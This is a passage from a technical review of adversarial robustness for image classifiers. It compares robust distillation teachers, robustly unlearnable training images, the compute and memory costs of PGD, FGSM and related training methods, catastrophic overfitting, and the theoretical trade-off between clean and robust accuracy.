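| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 70.69% | 46.40% | 37% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.20% | 68% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (LTD) | 46 million | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 48.10% | 54% |
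| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 42.05% | 15% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 48.50% | 65% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.37% | 37% |

The three WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same architecture, yet their students differ by more than six points. The ResNet-18 teacher's students did worse than TRADES, even though the teacher is no larger than they are.

### Attacks that transfer from student to teacher

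Lee and Chung asked whether the perturbation that training finds against the student also affects the teacher. Let δ_S be the student's perturbation and δ_T the one that an attack on the teacher would find. The attack transfers if

KL(t(x + δ_S) ‖ t(x)) ≥ KL(t(x + δ_S) ‖ t(x + δ_T))

An attack on the student transfers to the teacher if the teacher's prediction on the attacked image is at least as close to its prediction under a direct attack as to its clean prediction. Suppose a two-class teacher gives the correct class 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under direct attack. If it gives 0.7 on the student's attacked image, the divergence is 0.154 from the clean prediction and 0.022 from the prediction under direct attack, so the attack transfers. If it gives 0.85, the divergences are 0.012 and 0.149, and the attack does not transfer. The teacher picks the correct class in every case, so an attack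 can transfer just by making the teacher less confident.

This measure predicts the outcome far better than the teacher's robustness does. Its correlation with the students' average accuracy is about 0.94 over the fifteen teachers. But the measure also depends on the student, because the student's weights determine δ_S. When a better training method made the record network's student more robust, the share of transferable attacks rose from 20% to 33% with the same teacher. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because good distillation increases transfer.

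Teachers with little transfer are also very confident on the student's attacked images. Entropy, −Σ p_k·log p_k, measures this confidence. It is zero when one class gets all the probability and 2.303 when ten classes share it equally. Low-entropy targets are close to hard labels, so they lose much of the benefit of soft labels.

To see how this affects the student, Lee and Chung trained students on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions on attacked test images. The students nearly agreed with each other when taught by the LTD teacher (average divergence 0.006) but disagreed strongly when taught by the WideResNet-28-10 teacher at 63.38% (0.306). Robust overfitting increased with disagreement.

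The best evidence that confidence is a cause comes from an experiment with a single teacher whose students did well. As more of the correct label was mixed into the teacher's outputs, the students' disagreement rose steadily, although the teacher's robustness and size stayed the same.

### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

The remedy, SAAD (sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation), multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked image, so images on which the teacher remains certain contribute little to the total loss. The distillation loss is AdaAD with the IGDM term.

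Entropy is only a rough stand-in for transfer. Lee and Chung derive a lower bound that connects the two, and acknowledge that it can become uninformative for confident teachers. But the bound cannot establish transfer for any teacher, because it is the entropy of one prediction plus the logarithm of the smallest probability in another, and this sum never exceeds zero, the threshold for transfer. Support for the weighting therefore comes from experiments, not from the bound.

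With the record network as teacher, a ResNet-18 trained with SAAD reached 50.34% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 44.94% for AdaAD with IGDM. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher (63.38%), the figures were 50.35% and 44.76%. However, SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later epochs, which AdaAD with IGDM did not do in this comparison. When the same averaging was added, AdaAD with IGDM reached 48.18% with the second teacher, so only about 2.2 of the 5.6 points gained come from the rest of SAAD. Without matched averaging, SAAD's gains were 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

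A better teacher helps more than better weighting. With an LTD-trained WideResNet-34-20 as teacher, AdaAD with IGDM reached 52.55% and SAAD reached 52.69%, both higher than any SAAD result with the record network. The weighting is most useful when the teacher can't be changed.

A teacher is usually right even when it is uncertain. Lee and Chung ranked the attacked training images by the teacher's entropy, and even among the most uncertain fifth, the two confident teachers they tested were right more than 94% of the time. Correcting the teachers' mistakes hardly changed SAAD's results. A similar correction ruined the results in Seguin and colleagues' experiments, but they trained their students without attacked images.

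### Training images that small networks cannot learn robustly

Confident targets are unlikely to be harmful on every image, because adversarial training works with hard labels, which are as confident as possible. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute the harm to a particular set of training images.

For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10: ten with PGD training, ten with TRADES and ten with ARD from each of four teachers. They then attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD, testing each network at its most robust epoch. They call an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks got it wrong, and learnable if all 60 got it right.

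| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Capacity therefore matters, though for particular images rather than as an overall gap between teacher and student. Larger networks reduce the number of images that every run misclassifies under attack, but they do not increase the number that every run classifies correctly. As a result, there are many more images that some runs classify correctly and others do not.

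The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100, where the unlearnable set shrinks from 14,727 images for MobileNetV2 to 1,652 for WideResNet-28-10. (The CIFAR-100 figures for WideResNet-34-10 are identical to those for CIFAR-10, possibly by a copying error.)

A ResNet-18 trained long enough can still classify nearly all of the "unlearnable" images correctly under attack, but apparently by memorising them. Lee and Chung tested this by shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images and leaving the other labels unchanged. PGD training still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the images with shuffled labels, and robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images did serious damage. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore seem to contribute almost nothing that the network can use on new images.

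### Why a confident teacher makes the student memorise noise

Lee and Chung built a model simple enough to allow proofs. It has two classes, +1 and −1, and each input consists of several patches. One patch holds a signal that gives the label, and the rest hold random noise. In most training images the signal is a feature u. In a few it is another feature, v, which the student cannot detect because its weights on v are fixed at zero.

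Both teachers in the model are robust, and both are confident on images with u. The "bad" teacher also uses v, so it is confident on every image. The "good" teacher ignores v and gives each class a probability of 0.5 on images that contain v.

The pull on the student's score is again the target's probability for the correct class minus the student's. On an image with v, the student starts with a probability close to 0.5, since it detects no signal:

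- A hard label pulls with a strength of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- A confident teacher, at 0.99 for example, pulls with 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49.
- An uncertain teacher pulls with 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Under the first two targets, the student has to raise its score using only what it can detect in the image, which is noise, so its weights grow along that image's noise pattern until it has memorised the image. The uncertain teacher's target barely moves the score, and pulls it back if it drifts away from zero.

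Memorised noise does little harm on clean test images, because the same pattern almost never occurs in them. But an attacker who knows the student's weights can add the pattern to any test image and make the student's response to it outweigh the response to u, so the student fails under attack even though it has learned u correctly.

Something similar happens in real networks. Between the best and last epochs of PGD training, a ResNet-18 lost its robustness on about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but it still classified more than 95% of those images correctly when they were not attacked.

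The theorems show that adversarial training drives the robust test error towards zero if every training image contains u, but leaves it at about one half or higher, no better than guessing, if a few contain v. Distillation from the confident teacher fails in the same way. Distillation from the uncertain teacher drives the error towards zero over a training period long enough for the confident teacher's student to memorise noise. The test images all contain u, so the failures occur on images that the student should be able to handle.

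### How far the proof reaches

The model assumes that the student cannot represent v, rather than deriving this from the student's size. The student has two layers, and a constraint holds its weights on v at zero throughout training. The theorems therefore describe what follows if a small network cannot represent a feature, but they don't show that a ResNet-18 has this limitation.

The restriction on the training attack matters more. During training, the attacker can change only the signal patch, whereas at test time it can change every patch. Lee and Chung argue that a failure in such an idealised setting must come from the teacher's targets. But the restriction also makes memorisation possible. Their conditions set a budget larger than any noise value, so an unrestricted attacker could erase the noise patches, and the student could not use them to fit the image. The experiment with shuffled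 labels shows that memorisation survives a full PGD attack in real networks, but the proof does not explain how.

The remaining conditions are also far from practice. The number of unlearnable images can grow only with the logarithm of the patch dimension, so there can be only a handful, whereas a ResNet-18 has 5,217 unlearnable images on CIFAR-10. The patch dimension must also exceed the square of the number of training images. However, the students still behaved as the theorems predict in a simulation with 200 training inputs and a patch dimension of only 100, so the effect does not seem to need such extreme values.

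A teacher can be confident without relying on a feature that the student lacks. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with PGD, saved checkpoints at its most robust epoch and at the end of training, and used each to teach a new ResNet-18. The early teacher prevented robust overfitting, while the late teacher made it worse. The teachers and students have the same capacity, so the late teacher was probably confident because it had memorised the training images. The calculation of the pull still applies in this case, since it depends only on the teacher's probabilities.

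### Confident and uncertain teachers compared

Lee and Chung tested this directly on CIFAR-10 by building training sets from learnable images and replacing up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, PGD training and distillation from a confident teacher overfitted more. A student distilled from an uncertain teacher kept its robust test accuracy even at 20%. Its robust training accuracy stayed below 100%, as expected if it did not fit the unlearnable images.

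They then compared two teachers across five distillation methods, using the full training set and a ResNet-18 student. The confident teacher was a WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues had trained on generated images. It has 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its average entropy on the unlearnable images is 0.059, about the same as when a prediction gives one class 99% probability. The uncertain teacher, the LTD-trained WideResNet-34-20, is less robust, with 57.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its average entropy on the same images is 1.882, about the same as when a prediction is split evenly among six or seven classes. "Drop" is the fall in robust test accuracy from the best epoch to the last, in percentage points.

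| Method | Confident teacher: AutoAttack | Drop | Uncertain teacher: AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 8.04 | 49.62% | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 7.62 | 48.66% | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 7.42 | 49.86% | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 8.03 | 52.08% | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 5.06 | 52.73% | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 7.23 | 50.59% | 0.53 |

Changing the teacher matters about twice as much as changing the method. The less robust teacher produced students that were ten points more robust on average and had slightly better clean accuracy.

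The confident teacher's students score almost the same as plain PGD training (40.85% in the weighting study). The theory predicts this, because a very confident teacher acts like a hard label. So such a teacher mostly fails to help, and it is harmful only compared with TRADES, with a better teacher, or with a network that stopped training earlier.

The table reports AutoAttack accuracy at the last epoch, and early stopping would narrow the gap. Under twenty-step PGD, the students' final averages are 42.46% and 54.97%. Adding back the accuracy each lost after its best epoch gives roughly 49.7% and 55.5%, which reduces the difference from 12.5 points to about six. At its best epoch, the confident teacher's student is about as robust as the PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Zi and colleagues, which had 49% to 51% depending on the version of the attack. The teacher's uncertainty seems to add several points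 even without late overfitting, though much less than the final 12.5-point difference.

Results at different perturbation budgets also support this. In the next table, the uncertain teacher is the LTD-trained WideResNet-34-10 and the confident one is the WideResNet-28-10 at 63.38%. The robust accuracies are apparently measured under PGD.

| Budget | Unlearnable images for ResNet-18 | Student of uncertain teacher | Student of confident teacher |
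|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

At 2/255, almost no images are unlearnable and the choice of teacher hardly matters. The unlearnable set and the gap between teachers both grow as the perturbation size rises to 8/255, but the gap narrows slightly at 10/255.

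### Choosing a teacher

Training 60 networks to find the unlearnable images would be far too expensive for anyone who just wants to pick a teacher. Lee and Chung propose a shortcut that needs one:

1. Train a network with the student's architecture using ordinary PGD training, and keep its most robust checkpoint.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies under attack.
3. Give the attacked versions of these images to each candidate teacher, and average the entropy of its predictions.
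4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Across 19 public networks, the correlation between a teacher's entropy and its student's robust accuracy was above 0.9, whether the reference network came from PGD training or from TRADES. The teacher's own clean and robust accuracy were poor predictors of the student's robust accuracy.

The criterion only makes sense for teachers that are already robust, because an untrained network would have close to the maximum entropy on every image and would teach a student nothing. The criterion also doesn't explain why some robust networks are much more confident than others. LTD trains on softened labels, which may explain why its networks stay uncertain and teach well, but a correlation across public networks cannot separate the effect of softened labels from the effects of other differences in training.

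Both studies come from the same two researchers and rely mainly on small students and CIFAR-10, so it would be valuable for another group to replicate them, preferably with early stopping or weight averaging for every student. The failure of Seguin and colleagues' long-trained teachers suggests the same conclusion, but only for students trained on clean images.

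## What each route costs to train

Choosing a teacher by Lee and Chung's method takes an extra run of PGD training, and the teacher itself needs training too. Training times from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the hardware, the architecture and the number of epochs. Counting passes through the network avoids most of this problem. A forward pass computes the outputs for one batch of images, and a backward pass computes the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights or the pixels.

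### Passes per batch

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. Each PGD step adds one of each, so a training step with K-step PGD takes 2(K + 1) passes.

*SORA* counts 12 forward and 11 backward passes for TRADES with a ten-step attack, or 23 in total. A fairer total is 24, because the last backward pass covers both the clean and the attacked batch and so takes about twice the usual work.

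Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for their gradient penalty. Two compute the input gradient, and the other three are for the second backward pass, which has to differentiate through the first two. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference version also takes five: a forward pass on the original image, another on the shifted image, one backward pass for the input gradient and two for the weights.

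| Method | Passes per batch | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 1 |
| FGSM training | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 |
| PGD training, 3 steps | 8 | 4 |
| PGD training, 10 steps | 22 | 11 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 24 | 12 |
| ARD, 10 steps | 22, plus 1 through the teacher | 11, plus the teacher |
| RSLAD, 10 steps | 24, plus 1 through the teacher | 12, plus the teacher |

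The count treats all passes as equally slow, which is accurate enough. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same eight V100 GPUs to measure the time per Swin-B batch, which was 0.749 seconds for ordinary training, 1.848 for the gradient penalty and 2.943 for three-step PGD. Dividing each time by the method's number of passes gives 0.375, 0.370 and 0.368 seconds per pass.

Training with the penalty therefore takes 63% as long as PGD training and reaches 92% of its robust accuracy. The penalty would save more time compared with ten-step PGD, but the ImageNet recipe that held the record needed only three steps. Starting from a pretrained network saved even more time, cutting a full run from about three weeks to one.

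### The cost of a teacher

Let c be the compute for one pass through the teacher, measured in passes through the student. ARD runs the teacher forward once per batch, so each batch takes the equivalent of 22 + c student passes, compared with 22 for training the student directly with ten-step PGD. If c is 4, that is 18% more. AdaAD also runs every attack step through the teacher, forward and backward, which brings the total to 21 teacher passes per batch. With the same teacher, a batch takes 22 + 84 = 106 student passes, nearly five times as many as direct training.

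The teacher's own training is a one-off cost. If it uses ten-step PGD on as many batches as the student, it costs as much as c direct runs of the student, and sharing the teacher among n students adds c/n runs to each. The table shows the resulting cost of an ARD student for c = 4. (These figures are arithmetic from the pass counts, not measured times.)

| Students sharing the teacher | Cost per student, in direct PGD runs |
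|---|---|
| 1 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 1.58 |
| 40 | 1.28 |

Each student's share of the one-off compute for training the teacher falls to a tenth of a direct run once 10c students use the teacher. That means 40 students in this example, or ten if the teacher is the same size as the student. Adding students does not reduce the 18% for the teacher's forward passes.

A user who downloads a public teacher doesn't have to train it, but training such a teacher from scratch could take far more compute than the table suggests. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues processed 500 million training samples, whereas a student trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs processes five million. Even if the two networks were the same size, a thousand students would have to share that teacher before each student's share of its training compute fell to a tenth of a direct run.

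Distillation on clean images takes much less compute, at 2 + c passes per batch. With c = 4, this is about a quarter of what ten-step PGD training needs, but only some teachers' robustness transfers to the student this way.

### Free adversarial training and FGSM with a random start

A single backward pass can compute the gradients with respect to both the weights and the input pixels. In the linear example, both gradients contain the factor −0.289, the negative of the wrong class's probability. Multiplying this factor by the input gives the weight gradient, and multiplying it by the weights gives the input gradient.

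Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains on each batch m times in a row, as *SORA* describes it. Each backward pass provides the gradients to update the weights and move the perturbation one step. The next batch starts from the perturbation left by the previous one. Each batch takes 2m passes, but the weights change m times, so training needs fewer epochs. With the recommended eight repeats and ten epochs, the total is 160 passes per training image.

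*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) went back to FGSM but started each attack from a random point within the budget of 8/255. This method, FGSM-RS, takes one step of 10/255 and clips the result to the budget. It needs four passes per batch, or 120 per image over 30 epochs, while ten-step PGD needs 660.

In *SORA*'s tests on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18), accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.23% for free adversarial training, 42.48% for FGSM-RS and 46.15% for ten-step PGD. The two single-step methods therefore had about four points less robust accuracy than PGD but used roughly 80% less training compute. FGSM-RS doesn't always work this well.

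### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly. Within an epoch or so, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. In an early example, a network from Mądry and colleagues scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

A simple loss curve shows how this can happen. Suppose that moving an image by t/255 in the FGSM direction gives a loss of

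0.3 + 0.05·t·(8 − t)

The loss starts at 0.3, peaks at 1.1 when t is 4, and returns to 0.3 when t is 8. A full FGSM step passes the peak and ends where the loss is as low as on the clean image, so training on the resulting image does little to change the network. PGD with steps of 2/255 stops at the peak, where the loss is high enough for the network to mislabel the image.

Measurements on a collapsed network are consistent with this. *SORA* reports that a PreActResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255 had 91.33% accuracy under FGSM at 5/255 but 38.17% at 3/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to below 0.2% at both budgets. Athalye and colleagues list an attack that gets weaker as its budget grows among the warning signs of gradient masking.

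The paper calls this pattern epsilon overfitting and attributes it to attacks that always have the same length.

In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) focuses on what happens after an overshoot. An abnormal adversarial example has a lower loss after the attack step than before it. Training on such examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin reports that suppressing them prevents the collapse, and also describes "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the network's layers, which small perturbations of the weights during training can disrupt.

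Abnormal examples may be more a part of the feedback than its trigger. In a training run that *SORA* tracked batch by batch, the input gradients began to lose alignment around batch 3,775. FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825, and the share of abnormal examples rose only after that. Suppressing abnormal examples also isn't always enough. Lin's method, AAER, had only 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of colorectal tissue.

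Vision transformers seem less prone to the problem. On CIFAR-10, a small transformer trained with plain FGSM had 21.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 22.21% it reached when trained with two-step PGD. But the same architecture collapsed on PathMNIST, and so did the Swin-B that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with FGSM on ImageNet.

### GradAlign

If the loss is close to linear within the budget, a single FGSM step finds nearly the worst perturbation. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, encourages this with the penalty

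λ · (1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)))

where η is a random perturbation within the budget and cos is the cosine similarity. It penalises changes in the gradient's direction, whereas gradient-norm penalties limit its length. GradAlign adds its penalty to FGSM training, so it belongs to both adversarial training and regularisation.

On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented the collapse seen with FGSM-RS. In *SORA*'s tests with a WideResNet-28-10, FGSM-RS fell to 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, while GradAlign reached 43.63%. With a ResNet-18, FGSM-RS averaged 14.15% over three runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, so it must have failed in some runs and succeeded in others. GradAlign reached 42.49% with almost no variation.

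The drawback is the amount of computation it needs, which the usual pass count greatly understates. *SORA* lists three forward and two backward passes, but one backward pass has to differentiate through gradients. Under Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' counting method, the two input gradients take four passes, differentiating through them takes six more, and training on the attacked image takes two. The total is 12 passes, three times as many as FGSM-RS needs.

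Measured times on CIFAR-10 agree with this estimate. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports 5,612 seconds for GradAlign and 1,902 for FGSM-RS. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, which is 4.4 times as long as FGSM-RS and longer than multi-step PGD training, which took 28,575 seconds. GradAlign's AutoAttack accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 17.87%, about two points below the best PGD result.

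### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 training methods in one codebase and ran each three times for 100 epochs. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, with no images beyond the standard training sets. This is a selection of their results, with accuracy under AutoAttack and peak GPU memory:

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Time | Memory | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy | Time | Memory |
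|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB | 19.77% | 28,573 s | 4.56 GB |
| PGD training | 44.33% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB | 17.04% | 28,575 s | 4.47 GB |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 s | 1.90 GB | 10.20% | 15,309 s | 6.58 GB |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB | 19.88% | 11,463 s | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB | 19.55% | 11,200 s | 18.57 GB |
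| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 1,824 s | 1.95 GB | 18.74% | 10,000 s | 6.64 GB |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB | 17.87% | 35,944 s | 6.76 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB | 18.79% | 8,163 s | 4.56 GB |
| Free adversarial training | 44.34% | 1,979 s | 1.40 GB | 13.51% | 8,293 s | 4.57 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB | 16.33% | 8,129 s | 4.56 GB |

NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. LIET removes label information to prevent collapse, FGSM-PGI uses information from earlier attacks to initialise each new one, and FGSM-RS-CS is designed to converge more smoothly. N-FGSM starts from a random point up to twice the perturbation budget from the clean image and doesn't clip the result to the budget.

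Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD row is the baseline. They say that every method uses weight averaging, but the six-point gap between the two PGD rows suggests that one of them doesn't. No single-step method beats the averaged version on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET's lead of 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet is within the variation between runs. LIET still comes within half a point of averaged PGD training on all three datasets, in 33% to 40% of the training time. FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest method on CIFAR-10. It takes about a quarter as long as averaged PGD training, and its accuracy is 1.85 points lower.

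The benchmark also shows that choosing a checkpoint can hide a collapse. Plain FGSM training, which ended at 0.00% in *SORA*'s tests, scores 37.28% in the benchmark. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, which could come from before the collapse. This is sensible in practice, but the resulting accuracy doesn't show whether the training after that checkpoint was wasted. Large variation between runs is a better sign of trouble. ELLE, the penalty on random points within the budget, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points.

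### SORA and the cost of tuning

The SORA method changes the length of the attack step to suit the current shape of the loss. If g is the input gradient before a step of size α and g′ the gradient after it, a quadratic approximation of the loss puts its peak at

α\* = α / (1 − sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁)

In the curve above, the slope is 0.4 at t = 0 and −0.4 at t = 8. A step of 8 therefore gives 8/(1 + 1) = 4, which is exactly where the peak is. If the slope hasn't decreased, the formula gives no positive peak and the method uses the largest step it allows.

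Computing g′ adds almost no computation, and the total stays at four passes per batch. The backward pass that updates the weights already runs through the attacked image, so it only has to continue to the input layer. The new step size comes too late for the current batch, so SORA applies a running average to the next one. It also replaces the α in the numerator with a constant. For each pixel value, it then draws a separate step between zero and α\*, so the attacks vary in length.

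The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18, averaged over three runs. TissueMNIST contains greyscale images of kidney cells, and its budget is 3/255 instead of 8/255.

| Method | Passes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 4 | 43.95% | 21.75% | 1.90% | 48.15% |
| SORA | 4 | 43.83% | 21.56% | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| PGD training, 2 steps | 6 | 42.30% | 20.72% | 40.84% | 46.75% |
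| PGD training, 10 steps | 22 | 46.15% | 22.88% | 50.70% | 48.56% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA uses the largest allowed step almost throughout training, so the step size rarely adapts and the result is close to N-FGSM's. On PathMNIST, the step size changes constantly, and removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

*SORA* argues that many fast methods are fast only if the right settings are already known. By pass count, one ten-step PGD run takes as much compute as five and a half single-step runs, so trying six settings of a single-step method takes more compute than the PGD run. On PathMNIST, even a search often failed to find settings that worked well. Five strengths of GradAlign's penalty gave at most 8.65% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73%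 to 39.84%.

The evidence that SORA avoids this problem is weaker than it looks. Its two main settings were themselves tuned on PathMNIST, where accuracy under PGD ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% across 27 combinations. TissueMNIST is a fairer test because nothing was tuned on it, and N-FGSM with its default settings was slightly ahead there on all four architectures. ELLE also did reasonably well on two datasets with a single penalty strength, reaching 43.08% on PathMNIST and 44.27% on CIFAR-10, less than a point below its best result there, although it takes twice as long to train as SORA.

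Two-step PGD is a strong alternative for anyone who wants to avoid tuning. It takes 50% more passes than SORA and is 1.5 points less robust on CIFAR-10. But it did not collapse in any of these tests, and it beat SORA by 3 to 9 points on PathMNIST with all four convolutional architectures.

### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save time is to run a full PGD attack on only part of each batch. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) attack 20% to 30% of the images and train on the rest unaltered. They choose the images whose logits change most, relative to the change in pixels, when the image is altered, for instance by flipping or cropping it.

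Running ten PGD steps on a fifth of the batch takes the equivalent of four full-batch passes instead of 20. The selection and the weight update add two passes each, making eight in total instead of the usual 22. Asante and colleagues report robust accuracy comparable to or higher than that of full adversarial training, and the shortest training time among the adversarial methods they timed.

The theoretical argument is less convincing. It shows that the ratio never exceeds the network's true local sensitivity if the altered copy lies within the perturbation budget, but a flip or a crop usually changes many pixels by far more than 8/255.

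### Memory

Extra PGD steps take time but hardly any memory, because each step can discard its intermediate results before the next one starts. In the FastAT Benchmark, FGSM-RS and PGD training with averaged weights both peak at 1.39 GB on CIFAR-10. Methods that compare several outputs or gradients in one loss need to keep more results in memory at once. *SORA* estimates that TRADES and GradAlign need about three times the memory of ordinary training, although GradAlign's measured peak is only 45% above that of FGSM-RS.

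Storing perturbations from earlier attacks can be a more serious limit. Keeping one for each of Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training images at 32-bit precision takes 4.9 GB, which probably explains much of the 18.57 GB that FGSM-PGI uses. For a million images at 224 × 224 pixels, the perturbations would take about 600 GB.

Distillation keeps the teacher in memory as well as the student. The weights of a WideResNet-34-10 teacher take about 185 MB at 32 bits each. If the teacher only runs forward, as in ARD and RSLAD, there is no need to store its intermediate results for a backward pass.

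### The cost of generated images

Generating images is a one-off computation, much like training a teacher. A diffusion model needs at least one forward pass per denoising step, so an image made in 20 steps takes at least 20 passes through the generator. Training on that image once with ten-step PGD takes 22 passes through the classifier. If the two networks are of similar size, generating an image therefore takes about as much compute as training on it once. Generation becomes a minor part of the total only if training uses each image many times or several projects share the images.

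Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images for the 500 million training samples of their record network, so each image appeared fewer than twice on average. Generated images also increase storage. At one byte per pixel value, the 50 million images of Wang and colleagues take about 154 GB, a thousand times as much as CIFAR-10's training set.

Pan and Yao exclude generated images from their benchmark partly because, they argue, very large generated sets can blur the boundary between training and test data and so inflate measured robustness. If so, some of the measured gain from this computation may come from training on images close to the CIFAR-10 test set, which would not help on other images.

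## How much clean accuracy each route gives up

An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 labels about 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The same architecture gets between 85% and 87% when trained on PGD examples made from the standard training set. Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy this much. If it does, a training method can at best reach a point on a fixed trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. If it doesn't, better methods or more data should raise both together.

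### A distribution with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that accuracy and robustness conflict for a simple distribution. Each input has one strong feature that attacks can barely affect and many weak features that they can easily reverse. With round numbers, it works like this:

- The label y is +1 or −1, equally often.
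- The strong feature equals y for 95% of inputs and −y for the rest.
- Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03·y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. Training for clean accuracy therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

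An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 has far too little to reverse the strong feature. But the attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which changes their mean from 0.03·y to −0.03·y. The average of the weak features then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the two results. Consider inputs with a strong feature of −1 and weak features that average about +0.03. Without an attack, nearly all of them have the label +1 and belong to the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, 95% of the inputs with the label −1 show the same pattern, and their strong feature is right. A classifier can't distinguish the two groups, so it must give both the same label. Choosing +1 gains a little clean accuracy but loses nearly all robustness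 on such inputs.

Adding up all the combinations of strong and weak features shows that robust accuracy is at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. This limit applies to every classifier, regardless of its size, training method or amount of data.

### Image classes lie further apart than the budget

The conflict arises because an attacked input from one class can look exactly like a clean input from the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) tested whether real images overlap in this way. It calls a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. All four image datasets it examined are r-separated for an r much larger than the usual perturbation budgets.

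For r-separated data, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class that has the nearest possible image. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the correct class is still the nearest.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* also presents neural networks that are both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, as a proof of concept. It concludes that there should be no inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and attributes the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods, which either let the network's output change too quickly near the images or produce networks that don't generalise well enough.

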